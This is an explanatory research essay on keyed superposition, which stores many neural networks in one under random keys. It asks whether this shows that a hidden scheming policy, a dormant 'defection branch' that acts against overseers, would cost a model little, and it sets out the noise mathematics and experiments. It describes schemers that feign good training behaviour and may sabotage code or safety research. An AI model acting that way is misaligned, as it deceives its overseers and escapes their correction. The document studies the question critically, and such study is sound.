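# What storing many models in one network under keys shows about the cost of a hidden scheming policy

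## The argument from cheap storage to cheap scheming

Keyed superposition stores several neural networks in the space that one would normally occupy. Each network has a key, usually a random pattern of plus and minus signs, which scrambles the network's numbers before they are added to a shared total. Applying the same key to that total recovers an approximate copy of the network. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues introduced the technique as "parameter superposition" in *Superposition of many models into one* (2019). They trained one network on fifty image-recognition tasks in a row, with almost no drop in performance on the first.

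Scheming is a term from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. A scheming system performs well during training and testing in order to gain power later.

Cheung and colleagues wanted to stop networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones, while people who write about scheming want to know whether training will produce systems with concealed aims. The two subjects are connected because a concealed aim has to be stored somewhere in the network. If one network has room for dozens of models, it is natural to suppose that one more policy would take up very little of its capacity.

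### Weights, training and nearly orthogonal vectors

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input enters as a vector $x$, or list of numbers. A layer of the network multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, or table of numbers, to produce a new vector $y = Wx$. Each entry of $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, so the numbers in $W$ are called weights, or parameters. Between layers, the network applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Without this function, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. Large language models have many billions of weights.

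Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. A loss function scores how far the network's outputs fall short on a batch of examples, and calculus gives the gradient, that is, how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

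where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small step size. Repeated over a great many batches, this is gradient descent (SGD, for stochastic gradient descent, in much of the literature). It is a short-sighted procedure. It makes whatever small change helps on the examples at hand, and if a weight has no effect on the outputs for those examples, its gradient is zero and the loss neither strengthens nor weakens it. Much of the dispute about hidden policies turns on that last property.

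The other idea needed is orthogonality. The dot product of two vectors, $u \cdot v$, is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and when it is zero the vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ each have length one, and that someone stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the single vector $s = au + bv$. Taking the dot product of $s$ with $u$ gives

$$s \cdot u = a + b\,(u \cdot v).$$

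If $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal, the second term is zero and we recover $a$ exactly. If they are only nearly orthogonal, a small fraction of $b$ leaks into the result. In a space of $N$ dimensions, at most $N$ directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another, but vastly more can be nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two random directions has a magnitude of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. So if a little leakage is acceptable, a system can store many more items than it has dimensions, though the leakage grows as more items are added to the sum.

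The rows of a weight matrix are vectors too. Cheung and colleagues started from the observation that networks usually have more weights than they need, so any one task uses only a small part of the space the rows lie in. Their keys move each model's rows into a different part of that space, nearly orthogonal to the others, so the models can share one matrix with little interference.

### Scheming policies and the defection branch

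In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps a system's inputs to its behaviour. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses "schemer" only for a model that understands the process training it and aims at whatever that process rewards, because it expects high reward now to bring power later, for itself or for other AIs. A scheming policy is the way such a model behaves.

The definition excludes a model that wants high scores for their own sake, and one that has simply learned the wrong goal. Carlsmith imagines training that rewards a model for collecting gold coins and leaves it with a liking for gold things in general. If that model is placed among gold cupcakes, it goes for them and its score drops. A schemer with the same liking would know that training rewards coins, and would collect them for as long as it expected this to help it get what it wanted.

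For example, two bookkeepers at a small firm both keep accurate accounts for six years. One is honest, but the other has noticed that the owner will eventually give sole control of the bank account to whoever has the cleanest record. He plans to empty the account on the day he gets control. Until then, an auditor comparing their ledgers could not tell them apart.

The dishonest bookkeeper's actions on the last day correspond to the defection branch, the part of a scheming policy that acts against the model's overseers only when the model judges that the time is right. The branch has to stay unused in training because any open defection there would hurt the model's score. The central observation of *training trace priors*, a set of working notes on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, is that a deceptive model needs machinery that specifies when and how to defect, and that this machinery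 never becomes active during training.

The conduct itself can lie dormant, but a schemer has to keep looking for an opportunity to act, perhaps throughout training. Some schemers might also do damage before an opportunity comes, for example by putting flaws into the code they write or holding back on safety research. Carlsmith calls this early undermining and treats it as optional. He compares it to the position of a spy on the Manhattan Project, who can pass for a loyal employee much more easily than he can sabotage the bomb. A schemer that only waits needs the fewest resources, so an argument that scheming needs few resources does best to start with that kind.

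### Four things that "cheap" could mean

Storing a second policy takes up parameters and may reduce the main policy's performance. Keyed superposition measures these two effects.

A hidden policy also requires computation on each input, to decide which policy applies and to carry it out. For a schemer, on Carlsmith's account, this includes reasoning from a distant goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, and checking whether a chance to escape control is real or a trap. Other work describes the difference between storing a policy and running it as one between simplicity and speed. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post about which network training selects when two perform equally well, defines both terms for a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Simplicity depends on how many states it takes to write the machine down, and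 speed on how many steps it runs on an average input, so a short program can still run for a very long time. As Carlsmith observes, a model that stores the conclusion "do well in training" no longer has to derive it afresh, but the stored conclusion may take up parameters of its own.

Training also has to find the policy. A network may have ample room for a behaviour and never acquire it, because gradient descent makes only small changes, and each has to improve performance, or at least not reduce it, when it is made. Carlsmith raises this as a difficulty for the idea that training could turn a harmless model into a schemer, since a model partway to a scheming motive may perform no better than one without any such motive.

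Finally, the policy has to survive further training. Developers rarely stop at one round, and later rounds change the same weights. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a similar worry about a schemer's goals. Once a model behaves well regardless of its ultimate goal, the exact content of that goal no longer affects its score, so the goal might drift.

### Why cost matters at all

Training keeps changes that lower the loss. If a hidden policy takes up weights or computation that could have improved the model's performance, gradient descent favors changes that repurpose them. Carlsmith finds this the most convincing explanation of why simplicity should count in training, because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves the others free for useful work.

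*Open question*, an informal post on the Alignment Forum, gives a sharper version of this idea. It discusses whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", an agent inside the circuit that solves the problem only because doing so serves some end of its own. If the daemon has to reason about whether it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just predict well. It would do the task equally well and could never reach a different decision. On this view, the smallest circuit contains no schemer, because scheming makes the circuit larger without improving its performance.

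The post offers this as an intuition, not a theorem, and some readers objected to it. One pointed out that if the task is to predict an opponent in a game, the smallest circuit that does so may well contain the opponent. Another thought that a minimal circuit might itself learn, and produce a deceptive system that way. Real training also doesn't search for the smallest circuit. It works on a network of fixed size, and Carlsmith stresses that it may leave enough slack for larger influences, such as when the developers happen to stop training, to outweigh minor inefficiencies.

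Even so, the resources scheming requires matter a good deal in the debate. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human models that understand their situation and come out of standard training. One reason he wasn't more worried was that a schemer must do extra reasoning, which he guessed would outweigh the advantage of having a simpler goal. That reason would no longer hold if scheming needed almost no extra resources. But it concerns the computation a model uses when it runs, so evidence about storage does not automatically bear on it. Nor would low resource requirements make scheming likely. Carlsmith's main ground for concern is that so many different goals would give a model a motive to scheme, and that concern would remain however much computation scheming took.

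### The argument in steps

No one appears to have argued in print that keyed superposition shows a hidden scheming policy would need few resources. The argument here is therefore a reconstruction.

1. One network can hold many models with little loss to any of them.
2. A scheming policy demands no more of a network than one further model does.
3. Ordinary training could put such a policy into the network.
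4. The policy would stay there through further training.
5. So a scheming policy is cheap.

Keyed superposition supports step 1 directly, at least for the networks and tasks tested so far. Step 2 has some support as an upper limit on storage, because a schemer would not need a complete second set of skills. It would speak the same languages and know the same facts before and after it defects. Carlsmith makes a related point about goals. Schemers and non-schemers both need concepts such as honesty and reward, so what matters is how much a different aim adds once those concepts are in place.

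Step 2 overlooks the computation needed to run a hidden policy. Cheung and colleagues chose a key for each task and supplied it to the network themselves, leaving a general method for choosing keys automatically outside the scope of their paper. A model with a hidden policy isn't given a key, so it must work out from its input whether to use that policy, and must keep checking while the answer is no. Step 3 also has a problem, because the random keys that keep the stored models apart were put in place before training began, whereas gradient descent would have to develop a separation of its own.

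A further objection to step 3 is that each model in keyed storage was trained separately, on its own task and examples and with its own key in place, so the gradient could shape it directly. A defection branch gets no such training. The gradient does not build it while it is inactive, and if it became active during training, it would raise the loss and gradient descent would tend to weaken it. It would have to arise as a by-product of something training does reward, such as skill at long-range planning in a model that has acquired a far-reaching goal.

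One objection to step 4 is that unused policies may erode. Nothing in the loss protects weights that never affect it, and many training set-ups include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the loss gradient counteracts it. A commenter on *training trace priors* described the result as "use it or lose it". Later training may also overwrite old weights as the network learns something else. This happened in Cheung and colleagues' comparison network, which had no keys and lost its earlier tasks as it learned new ones. With keys, the earlier tasks survived, which gives step 4 some support, but only for policies protected by a key.

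The strength of the last two objections depends on what a defection branch is made of. Another commenter on *training trace priors* described a model that has seen only sums of two single digits, with the smaller digit first, and then correctly answers 10 + 2. The input is new, but the model may well be using the same procedure as before, with no part of the network becoming active for the first time. If defection likewise applies an old skill to an unfamiliar situation, then ordinary training has been building and maintaining most of the branch from the start. The hidden policy could then require few additional resources, for reasons unrelated to storing a second model.

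## Mathematical analysis of storage under keys

Whether one network can hold many models with little loss depends on how much the stored models disturb one another. For a single layer, algebra gives an almost complete answer. The disturbance grows with the number of models and shrinks as the layer gets wider. It also depends on how strongly the wanted model's weights respond to the input. This last dependence can easily change the figures by a factor of five, but Cheung and colleagues cover it only briefly in the appendix where they prove their results.

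### Storing and retrieving a layer

Suppose that $K$ models each have a layer with $M$ inputs and $N$ outputs. The layer of model $i$ is a matrix $W_i$ with $N$ rows, one per output, and $M$ weights in each row. Its key is a matrix $C_i$ that has an inverse, $C_i^{-1}$, which undoes its effect. To store the models, multiply each one by the inverse of its key and add up the results:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{K} W_i C_i^{-1}.$$

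The total $W$ is no larger than a single $W_i$. To retrieve model $k$, multiply the total by that model's key:

$$W C_k = W_k + \sum_{i \neq k} W_i C_i^{-1} C_k.$$

Model $k$ comes back intact, because its key and the inverse cancel. The other models do not cancel, and each leaves a scrambled copy of itself in the sum. A network has no need to write out the retrieved matrix, since $(WC_k)x = W(C_k x)$. It can apply the key to the input $x$ and then use the shared weights as they stand. Its output is

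$$y = W_k x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \sum_{i \neq k} W_i C_i^{-1} C_k x,$$

where $W_k x$ is what model $k$ would produce alone and $\varepsilon$ is the retrieval noise. In a deep network each layer has its own keys, and the non-linear function follows as usual.

For example, take two models with four inputs and one output, whose weights are $(3, 1, 2, 2)$ and $(1, 2, 2, 1)$. Let the first key be the signs $(+,-,+,-)$ and the second $(+,+,-,-)$. Multiplying each model's weights by its key and adding the results gives the stored row $(4, 1, 0, -3)$. Applying the first key to this row gives $(4, -1, 0, 3)$. On the input $(1,1,1,1)$, these weights produce 6, while the first model alone would produce 8 and the two models added without keys would produce 14. The individual weights are badly wrong, but their errors partly cancel when the layer adds up its terms, and keyed storage depends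 entirely on that cancellation.

Retrieval cannot be exact in general, because $K$ matrices contain $KMN$ numbers and the total contains only $MN$. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about a scheme that stores compressed descriptions of images under keys, and shows that random keys do not reduce the overall size of the noise. The calculation also applies to weights. A row retrieved from fifty models of equal size comes with noise about seven times as long as the row itself, because 49 nearly orthogonal vectors of equal length add up to one that is about $\sqrt{49}$ times as long. This noise is tolerable only because it spreads over all $M$ dimensions, and only its component along the input affects the layer's output.

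### Types of key

A sign key is a list of $M$ random signs, one for each input, and it is its own inverse because flipping a sign twice restores it. A phase key uses complex numbers of length one, $e^{i\phi}$, where $\phi$ is a random angle. Multiplying an entry by $e^{i\phi}$ rotates it by $\phi$, and multiplying by $e^{-i\phi}$ rotates it back. Sign keys are phase keys whose angles are all 0 or 180 degrees. A rotation key is a full $M \times M$ matrix that rotates the input vector to a random direction, mixing its entries.

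Cheung and colleagues also describe a way to make many phase keys from one. If the first key has angles $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$, the key for model $k$ has angles $k\phi_1, \dots, k\phi_M$, which is the first key raised to the power $k$. Once the network has the first key, the key for each further model requires only the number $k$.

| Type of key | Effect on the input | Extra parameters for each further model |
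|---|---|---|
| Sign | Keeps or flips each entry | $M$ |
| Phase | Turns each entry through its own random angle | $M$ |
| Powers of one phase key | Turns each entry through $k$ times a fixed angle | 1 |
| Rotation | Turns the whole vector, mixing its entries | $M^2$ |

Phase keys also need complex weights, each of which takes two ordinary numbers to store. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a sign key adds 2,048 signs, while a rotation key adds about 4.2 million numbers, as many as a separate model would. Cheung and colleagues call rotations impractical for this reason.

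Storing a sign key takes even less memory than storing 2,048 signs. *RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) uses random sign flips to compress families of models fine-tuned (trained further for particular tasks) from a common base. It stores only the seed of a random number generator and recreates each key when needed, so the keys take up almost no memory.

All these keys leave the length of a vector unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the signs with random numbers from a normal distribution, which does change lengths, and accuracy was much lower. In the retrieval formula, undoing such a key means dividing by its entries. Dividing by an entry close to zero greatly enlarges whatever the other models have stored in that position, which can reduce accuracy.

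### The mean and variance of the noise

For sign keys the proof takes only a few lines. Consider one output of the layer and one unwanted model $s$, whose weights for that output form the row $w$. The noise from this model is

$$\varepsilon_s = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j x_j b_j, \qquad b_j = c_{s,j}\, c_{k,j},$$

where $c_{s,j}$ and $c_{k,j}$ are the signs that the two keys give to input $j$. If the keys come from independent coin flips, the product of two signs is itself a fair coin flip. Its average is zero, so the average of $\varepsilon_s$ over all possible keys is also zero:

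$$E[\varepsilon_s] = \sum_j w_j x_j \, E[b_j] = 0.$$

The variance is the average of $\varepsilon_s^2$. Squaring the sum produces a term for every pair of inputs $j$ and $l$:

$$E[\varepsilon_s^2] = \sum_{j,l} w_j x_j \, w_l x_l \, E[b_j b_l].$$

When $j$ and $l$ differ, $b_j$ and $b_l$ are independent and the average of their product is zero. When they are the same, $b_j^2 = 1$. Only the squares remain:

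$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_s) = \sum_j w_j^2 x_j^2 = \lVert w \odot x \rVert^2,$$

where $w \odot x$ is the list of products $w_j x_j$ and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The noise from two different unwanted models is uncorrelated, because $c_s$ and $c_t$ are independent, so the variances add. With $K-1$ unwanted models of similar size, the typical noise is $\sqrt{K-1}$ times the noise from one.

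The error averages to zero over the possible choices of keys. Once the keys are fixed, a given input produces the same error every time, so repeating the calculation does not average it away.

Phase keys give the same variance, with $|b_j|^2 = 1$ in place of $b_j^2 = 1$. Powers of a single key also give this variance, although the resulting keys are far from independent. The noise that model $s$ adds to model $k$ depends on the angles $(k-s)\phi_j$, and any non-zero integer multiple of a uniformly random angle is also uniformly random. The contributions from different models are uncorrelated for the same reason.

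With a rotation key the variance is exactly $\lVert w \rVert^2 \lVert x \rVert^2 / M$, because a random rotation makes $w$ equally likely to point in any direction. The squared coordinates of a vector of length one add up to 1, so by symmetry each of the $M$ coordinates has an average square of $1/M$. Sign keys come close to this variance unless large weights tend to fall on large inputs, in which case they can do much worse. If $x$ has a single non-zero entry, for example, the noise is one product with a random sign, with no other terms to cancel it.

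Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by randomly shuffling the entries as well as flipping their signs. This gives exactly the same variance as a full rotation, but the key consists of only one shuffle and one list of signs.

### The noise relative to the signal

The noise matters only in comparison with the wanted output. Let $w_k$ be the wanted model's row. Its output is

$$w_k \cdot x = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta,$$

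where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. If all the models have rows of about the same length, and the noise has the variance of the rotation case, then

$$\frac{\text{typical noise}}{\text{wanted output}} \approx \frac{1}{|\cos\theta|}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{M}}.$$

Cheung and colleagues summarise their result using only the square root, which is correct when the products $w_{k,j}x_j$ in the wanted output all have the same sign and about the same size. If each of the $M$ products is about $a$, the wanted output is about $Ma$. An unwanted model with products of the same size adds noise of only about $\sqrt{M}\,a$, because its signs are random. The ratio of noise to wanted output is then about $1/\sqrt{M}$ for each unwanted model.

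In most layers, however, some of the products are positive and others negative, so the wanted output is what remains after much of the sum cancels. The noise does not shrink with it, because its variance is a sum of squares and does not depend on the signs. Cheung and colleagues' proof for sign keys assumes that every product contributes a similar share of the wanted output, and therefore assumes coherence. In their variance formulas, the cosine is squared for sign keys, appears to the first power for phase keys and is absent for rotations. The rotation result needs no assumption about how weights and inputs line up, and dividing the noise by the wanted output then leaves the cosine in the denominator.

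*MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023), a separate line of work, finds the same dependence. It sends several inputs through one network at the same time, each under its own random key. With sign keys, it bounds the probability that the other inputs will distort a wanted dot product by more than a chosen fraction. In the usual case, the bound depends on the number of dimensions multiplied by the square of the cosine, so a network needs four times as many dimensions to keep the same relative error when the cosine halves.

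The simpler formula is accurate for the memories that inspired keyed superposition. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) analyses systems that store a sequence of symbols by adding up random vectors. For $K$ symbols in $M$ dimensions, it finds a signal-to-noise ratio of about $\sqrt{M/K}$, whether the system separates the symbols by shuffling their entries, by random phases or by random rotations. These systems look for a symbol by comparing the memory with that symbol's own vector, so the cosine is 1. A neural network multiplies its weights by inputs that are not copies of them, and the cosine is usually well below 1.

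### Worked figures

The table gives the typical noise as a percentage of the wanted output, first for the coherent case and then for a cosine of 0.2.

| Models stored ($K$) | Inputs to the layer ($M$) | Coherent case | Cosine of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 128 | 62% | 309% |
| 50 | 2,048 | 15.5% | 77% |
| 2 | 128 | 8.8% | 44% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 2.2% | 11% |

The cosine of 0.2 is illustrative rather than measured, but it is not pessimistic. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in 128 dimensions and 0.02 in 2,048, so weights with a cosine of 0.2 respond to their input much more strongly than random weights would.

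The argument about scheming needs room for only one extra policy, so the rows for two models matter most. In a wide layer, a second model of equal size adds a small amount of noise, between 2 and 11 per cent. The first extra model also has the largest effect. In the coherent case with 2,048 inputs, going from one model to two raises the noise from zero to 2.2 per cent, while going from fifty to fifty-one raises it from 15.5 to 15.6 per cent. An ordinary network starts with no such noise, so adding a second policy would cause the larger, first increase.

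These percentages do not translate directly into wrong answers, because a classifier's answer depends only on which output is highest, and noise can disturb every output without changing that. Frady and colleagues give a formula for the simplest decision, a choice between two candidate symbols. With fifty symbols stored in 128 dimensions, it predicts the right choice about 87 per cent of the time. In 2,048 dimensions, it predicts about three errors in a million. Both figures assume a cosine of 1 and a single step of retrieval, whereas a deep network passes the noise of each layer on to the next. Experiments are needed to show how far accuracy falls in real networks.

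### A hidden model with smaller weights

A second policy might have much smaller weights than the main one. Suppose that its rows are $r$ times as long as the main model's, with $r$ less than 1, and that both models have the same typical cosine. The main model then suffers noise of

$$\frac{r}{|\cos\theta|\sqrt{M}}$$

relative to its output, while the hidden model, when someone retrieves it, suffers

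$$\frac{1}{r\,|\cos\theta|\sqrt{M}}.$$

With 2,048 inputs, a cosine of 0.2 and $r = 0.5$, the noise in the main model falls from 11 to 5.5 per cent and the noise in the hidden model doubles to 22 per cent. With $r = 0.1$, the main model's noise is only 1.1 per cent, which would be hard to notice, but the hidden model's noise reaches 110 per cent, which is larger than the model's own output. The product of the two noise levels is the same for every $r$, so reducing one always raises the other. Amplifying the hidden model's output after retrieval does not help, because it amplifies the noise by the same factor. At $r = 0.1$, the layer would need 204,800 inputs to reduce the hidden model's noise to 11 per cent.

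So a policy can be unusable even when storing it barely affects the main model. This weakens the argument that a network can easily scheme because it can easily store a hidden policy, at least for a policy with a complete set of small weights of its own. A narrow policy would be less noisy. If the hidden model only has to respond to a few kinds of input, and its weights align almost perfectly with them, its noise at $r = 0.1$ is 22 per cent.

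The calculation changes more fundamentally if the hidden policy shares the main model's weights and stores only its differences from them. Zhou and colleagues use this arrangement. They keep the base model as it is, outside the keyed sum, and place only the deltas under keys:

$$\Theta = \Theta_0 + \lambda \sum_i O_i \Delta_i,$$

where $\Theta_0$ is the base model, $\Delta_i$ is the delta of model $i$, $O_i$ is its key and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. To retrieve model $k$, they undo its key on the sum and add the result to the base. The base model's weights then contribute no noise at all, and what remains depends on the sizes of the other deltas. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 reduces the noise further, but it also weakens the delta that they want, which pulls the retrieved model back towards the base. A small hidden delta would still face noise from any larger delta in the same sum, though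 not from the main model's general skills, which it would be using itself.

### Training one stored model

The analysis so far has assumed that each model was fully trained before it was stored. In the experiment with fifty tasks, Cheung and colleagues instead trained the models one after another inside the shared matrix. This can work because, by their Proposition 3, a training step on one stored model changes that model in nearly the same way as it would if the model were alone.

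Take a sign key $b$ and treat the weights as one long vector. Let $f(w)$ be the loss of the wanted model as a function of its own weights. Retrieval turns the shared weights $W$ into $W \odot b = w + e$, where $e$ is the noise from the other models, so the loss of the shared network is $f(W \odot b)$. By the chain rule of calculus, its gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$b \odot \nabla f(w + e),$$

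where $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the model's own loss. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this from $W$. To see what has happened to the wanted model, apply its key again. The retrieved weights have changed by

$$-\eta \; b \odot b \odot \nabla f(w+e) = -\eta \, \nabla f(w + e),$$

because every sign squared is 1. The key has dropped out.

For keys in general, let $J$ be the matrix showing how each retrieved weight depends on each shared one. The key drops out when

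$$J J^{T} = I,$$

where $J^{T}$ is $J$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. Real keys satisfy this condition when they preserve lengths, and phase keys satisfy its complex equivalent. If retrieval multiplied some weight by 3 instead of by a sign, gradient descent would change that weight nine times as fast as it should.

The condition deals with the key, but the gradient is still taken at $w + e$, the weights as shifted by the noise. To conclude that training proceeds as if the model were alone, Cheung and colleagues assume that the noise barely changes the outputs or the gradient. This is reasonable when the noise is 2 per cent of the output, but doubtful at 77 per cent.

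Training in place also has an advantage over storing finished models. The loss reflects the network's actual outputs, including noise, so gradient descent can adjust the current model to offset noise from the models already stored, though not from models added later. The variance formula assumes that the weights do not depend on the keys, so it may overstate the error for models trained in place.

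Each training step on model $k$ also changes the weights retrieved with the key of another model $s$. The signs of this change are scrambled by $c_s \odot c_k$, so it adds noise with a mean of zero. Because the scrambling pattern is the same at every step, the noise depends on the net change in model $k$'s weights, and steps that cancel out add no noise overall.

Proposition 3 therefore covers only the model whose key is in use. A stored model whose key is not in use gets no useful training, only noise from training the other models and any shrinkage from weight decay.

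### What the result depends on

The derivation uses random keys chosen without regard to the weights and inputs, so chance alone keeps the models separate. The keys don't have to be fully independent of one another, because the variance formula also holds when they are powers of a single key.

Cheung and colleagues also assume that the inputs have a low intrinsic dimension, which means that they vary in far fewer ways than they have entries. Images are a standard example, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. The cosine shows why this matters. Suppose that the inputs lie in a space of $d$ dimensions within the full $M$. Gradient descent changes each row of weights by adding multiples of the inputs, so what the row learns lies in the same $d$ dimensions. If rows and inputs point in all directions within that space equally often, the square of their cosine averages $1/d$, and the ratio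 of noise to wanted output becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)\,d}{M}}.$$

A cosine of 0.2 corresponds to $d = 25$. The noise grows as large as the wanted output when $(K-1)d$ reaches $M$, so a layer with 2,048 inputs can hold about eighty such models, and far fewer if the noise must stay small. If the inputs vary in all $M$ dimensions, so $d = M$, a single extra model produces noise as large as the output. Extra models fit only in dimensions the inputs leave unused, so a network trained on richer data would have less room for them.

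Finally, retrieval requires the right key. If the network applies a key that belongs to none of the stored models, nothing cancels and all $K$ models contribute noise. A hidden policy has no outside key, so the network's own neurons would have to select it. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that neurons can compute far fewer things than they can store.

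## Experiments that store separate models under designed keys

Researchers have measured how much accuracy whole networks lose when they store several models, which cannot be predicted from the noise formula for a single layer. They tested image classifiers and small language models. They chose the keys and told the network which one to use, so their results apply to storing models, not to how a network would choose a policy.

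A fair test compares a retrieved model with the same model stored alone, and storage is near-lossless if the two differ by no more than about one percentage point. Some published comparisons are instead between a network with keys and one without, which shows that the keys help but doesn't measure how much performance a model loses by being stored with others.

### Learning fifty tasks in sequence

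MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. Cheung and colleagues made fifty tasks from it by shuffling the pixels. Each task applies its own random order to every image and keeps the labels the same. A network that takes in the pixels as a plain list can learn one order as easily as another, but what it learns from one task is of little use on the next because the informative pixels have moved.

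The network trained on each task for 1,000 batches, then moved to the next with a new set of random keys. It had two hidden layers between the input and the output. Cheung and colleagues varied the width of these layers from 128 to 2,048 units, where a unit is one entry in the layer's output.

Accuracy on the first task gives the cleanest measure of how much accuracy a model loses when others are stored with it. When the network finished that task, it held no other models, so its score at that point is the score of a model stored alone. With sign keys and 2,048 units, the score was virtually unchanged after the other 49 tasks, but it fell in narrow networks. Without keys it fell a long way, and extra width helped only slightly. The first task is also a hard case, because all the noise affecting it comes from models added later, and its own training could not compensate for that noise.

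Cheung and colleagues also report that, after training on all fifty tasks, average accuracy on the last ten was 97.6 per cent with sign keys and 61.8 per cent without. The network had learned these ten most recently, and the very last had no later training to disturb it, so the average is weak evidence about the older tasks. It is also reported without a score for a network trained on one task alone, so it shows that keys prevent a collapse in accuracy but not that storage is nearly lossless.

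Two earlier methods, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, prevent that collapse without keys by discouraging changes to the weights that mattered most for old tasks. Cheung and colleagues report scores of 97.0 and 97.2 per cent for them, taken from an earlier paper.

The type of key mattered only when capacity was limited. With 256 units, rotation keys preserved the first task best, followed by phase keys and then sign keys. With 2,000 units, phase and sign keys performed about equally well. Part of the phase keys' advantage over sign keys in the small network may come from the extra capacity of their complex-valued weights.

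The network that held fifty tasks had 2,048 units in each hidden layer and about 5.8 million weights. A network with 128 units in each hidden layer has about 118,000 weights, so fifty separate ones would have about as many in total, 5.9 million. A network that narrow is quite enough for handwritten digits, so most of the wide network was spare from the start.

Width has an effect in the direction the formula predicts, but the match is not exact. Widening the hidden layers doesn't change the first layer's 784 inputs, so the typical noise in each of its units should stay the same. The improvement presumably comes from the later layers, which gain inputs, and from averaging errors over more units.

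Cheung and colleagues then tried ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then on four more sets of ten classes, for 20,000 steps each. All five tasks shared the same ten outputs, so each output stood for a different kind of object in each task. An ordinary network lost its ability on CIFAR-10, and giving each task its own output layer only partly solved the problem. With sign keys, the network lost little of that ability, but Cheung and colleagues show the loss only as a curve and don't give a number.

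The researchers had similar success with images that rotate slightly at every step, as long as ten keys covered each full turn. They had less success with a thousand keys, one for each step. They left open how many models a network can hold but expected the answer to depend on the architecture and the tasks.

A network can avoid interference altogether if its weights never change. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) leave the weights at their random starting values and learn a mask for each task that switches some of the connections off. They report better results on shuffled digits than keyed methods. However, each new task's mask takes one bit of storage per weight. On a hundred tasks made from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the masks took up about twice as much space as one ordinary network. Accuracy was 89.6 per cent, against 92.6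 per cent for a hundred separate networks.

### Dividing one network's capacity

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, used a different kind of key and trained all their models at the same time. Their key reorders the weights in each layer, so the same weights form one network in their original order and another in the key's order. At each training step, they ran a batch of examples from each task through that task's version of the network, added up the losses, and changed the shared weights to reduce the total.

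The models in this arrangement share every weight, but each model uses it in a different position. Training therefore has to find one set of values that works for all the models, rather than summing finished models. Each model also gets useful gradients throughout training, whereas the older models in the fifty-task experiment got none.

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18 with about 25.6 million weights, on four tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes), house numbers from street photographs, and German road signs. They used two kinds of normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range. The table gives the accuracy on each task for a network trained on that task alone and for one trained on all four.

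| Task | Batch normalisation, alone | Batch normalisation, all four | Group normalisation, alone | Group normalisation, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| House numbers | 97.9% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| Road signs | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% |

The gaps range from 0.1 to 0.6 points with batch normalisation, so storage is nearly lossless on all four tasks. With group normalisation they range from 0.7 to 3.3 points, and only the road-sign task stays within one point.

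One likely reason is that Guo and colleagues kept a separate set of batch normalisation parameters for each key. Batch normalisation rescales outputs using averages over many examples, which the network has to store, whereas group normalisation computes its averages afresh from each input. But the two kinds of network also differ in other ways, since the group-normalised one scored seven points lower on CIFAR-100 even when that was the only task it learned. Its four-task results on the two CIFAR sets also varied by one to two points between runs, so the size of those gaps is uncertain.

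Results for pairs of tasks are closer to the case of one hidden policy. Even with group normalisation, no task lost more than 0.9 points of accuracy when it shared the network with one other, and CIFAR-100 did slightly better than it did alone. One loss was larger, in a batch-normalised network that predicted the house number as a point on a numerical scale instead of choosing one of ten classes. Sharing that network with road signs reduced house-number accuracy from 95.8 to 94.0 per cent. Guo and colleagues call the effect negligible, but it is larger than any loss in the table for four tasks with batch normalisation.

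Guo and colleagues also trained up to ten models on the same task, each with its own key. With ten keys, the average model lost 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more than ResNet-50. Averaging the models' predictions raised accuracy by about as much as it does with independently trained networks, so the models were making different mistakes.

To see how much of the network each model could use, the experiments compared each model with a network compressed by HashedNet, an older method that makes groups of connections share a single value. With $K$ keys, each model was about as accurate as a single network compressed to $1/K$ of its weights.

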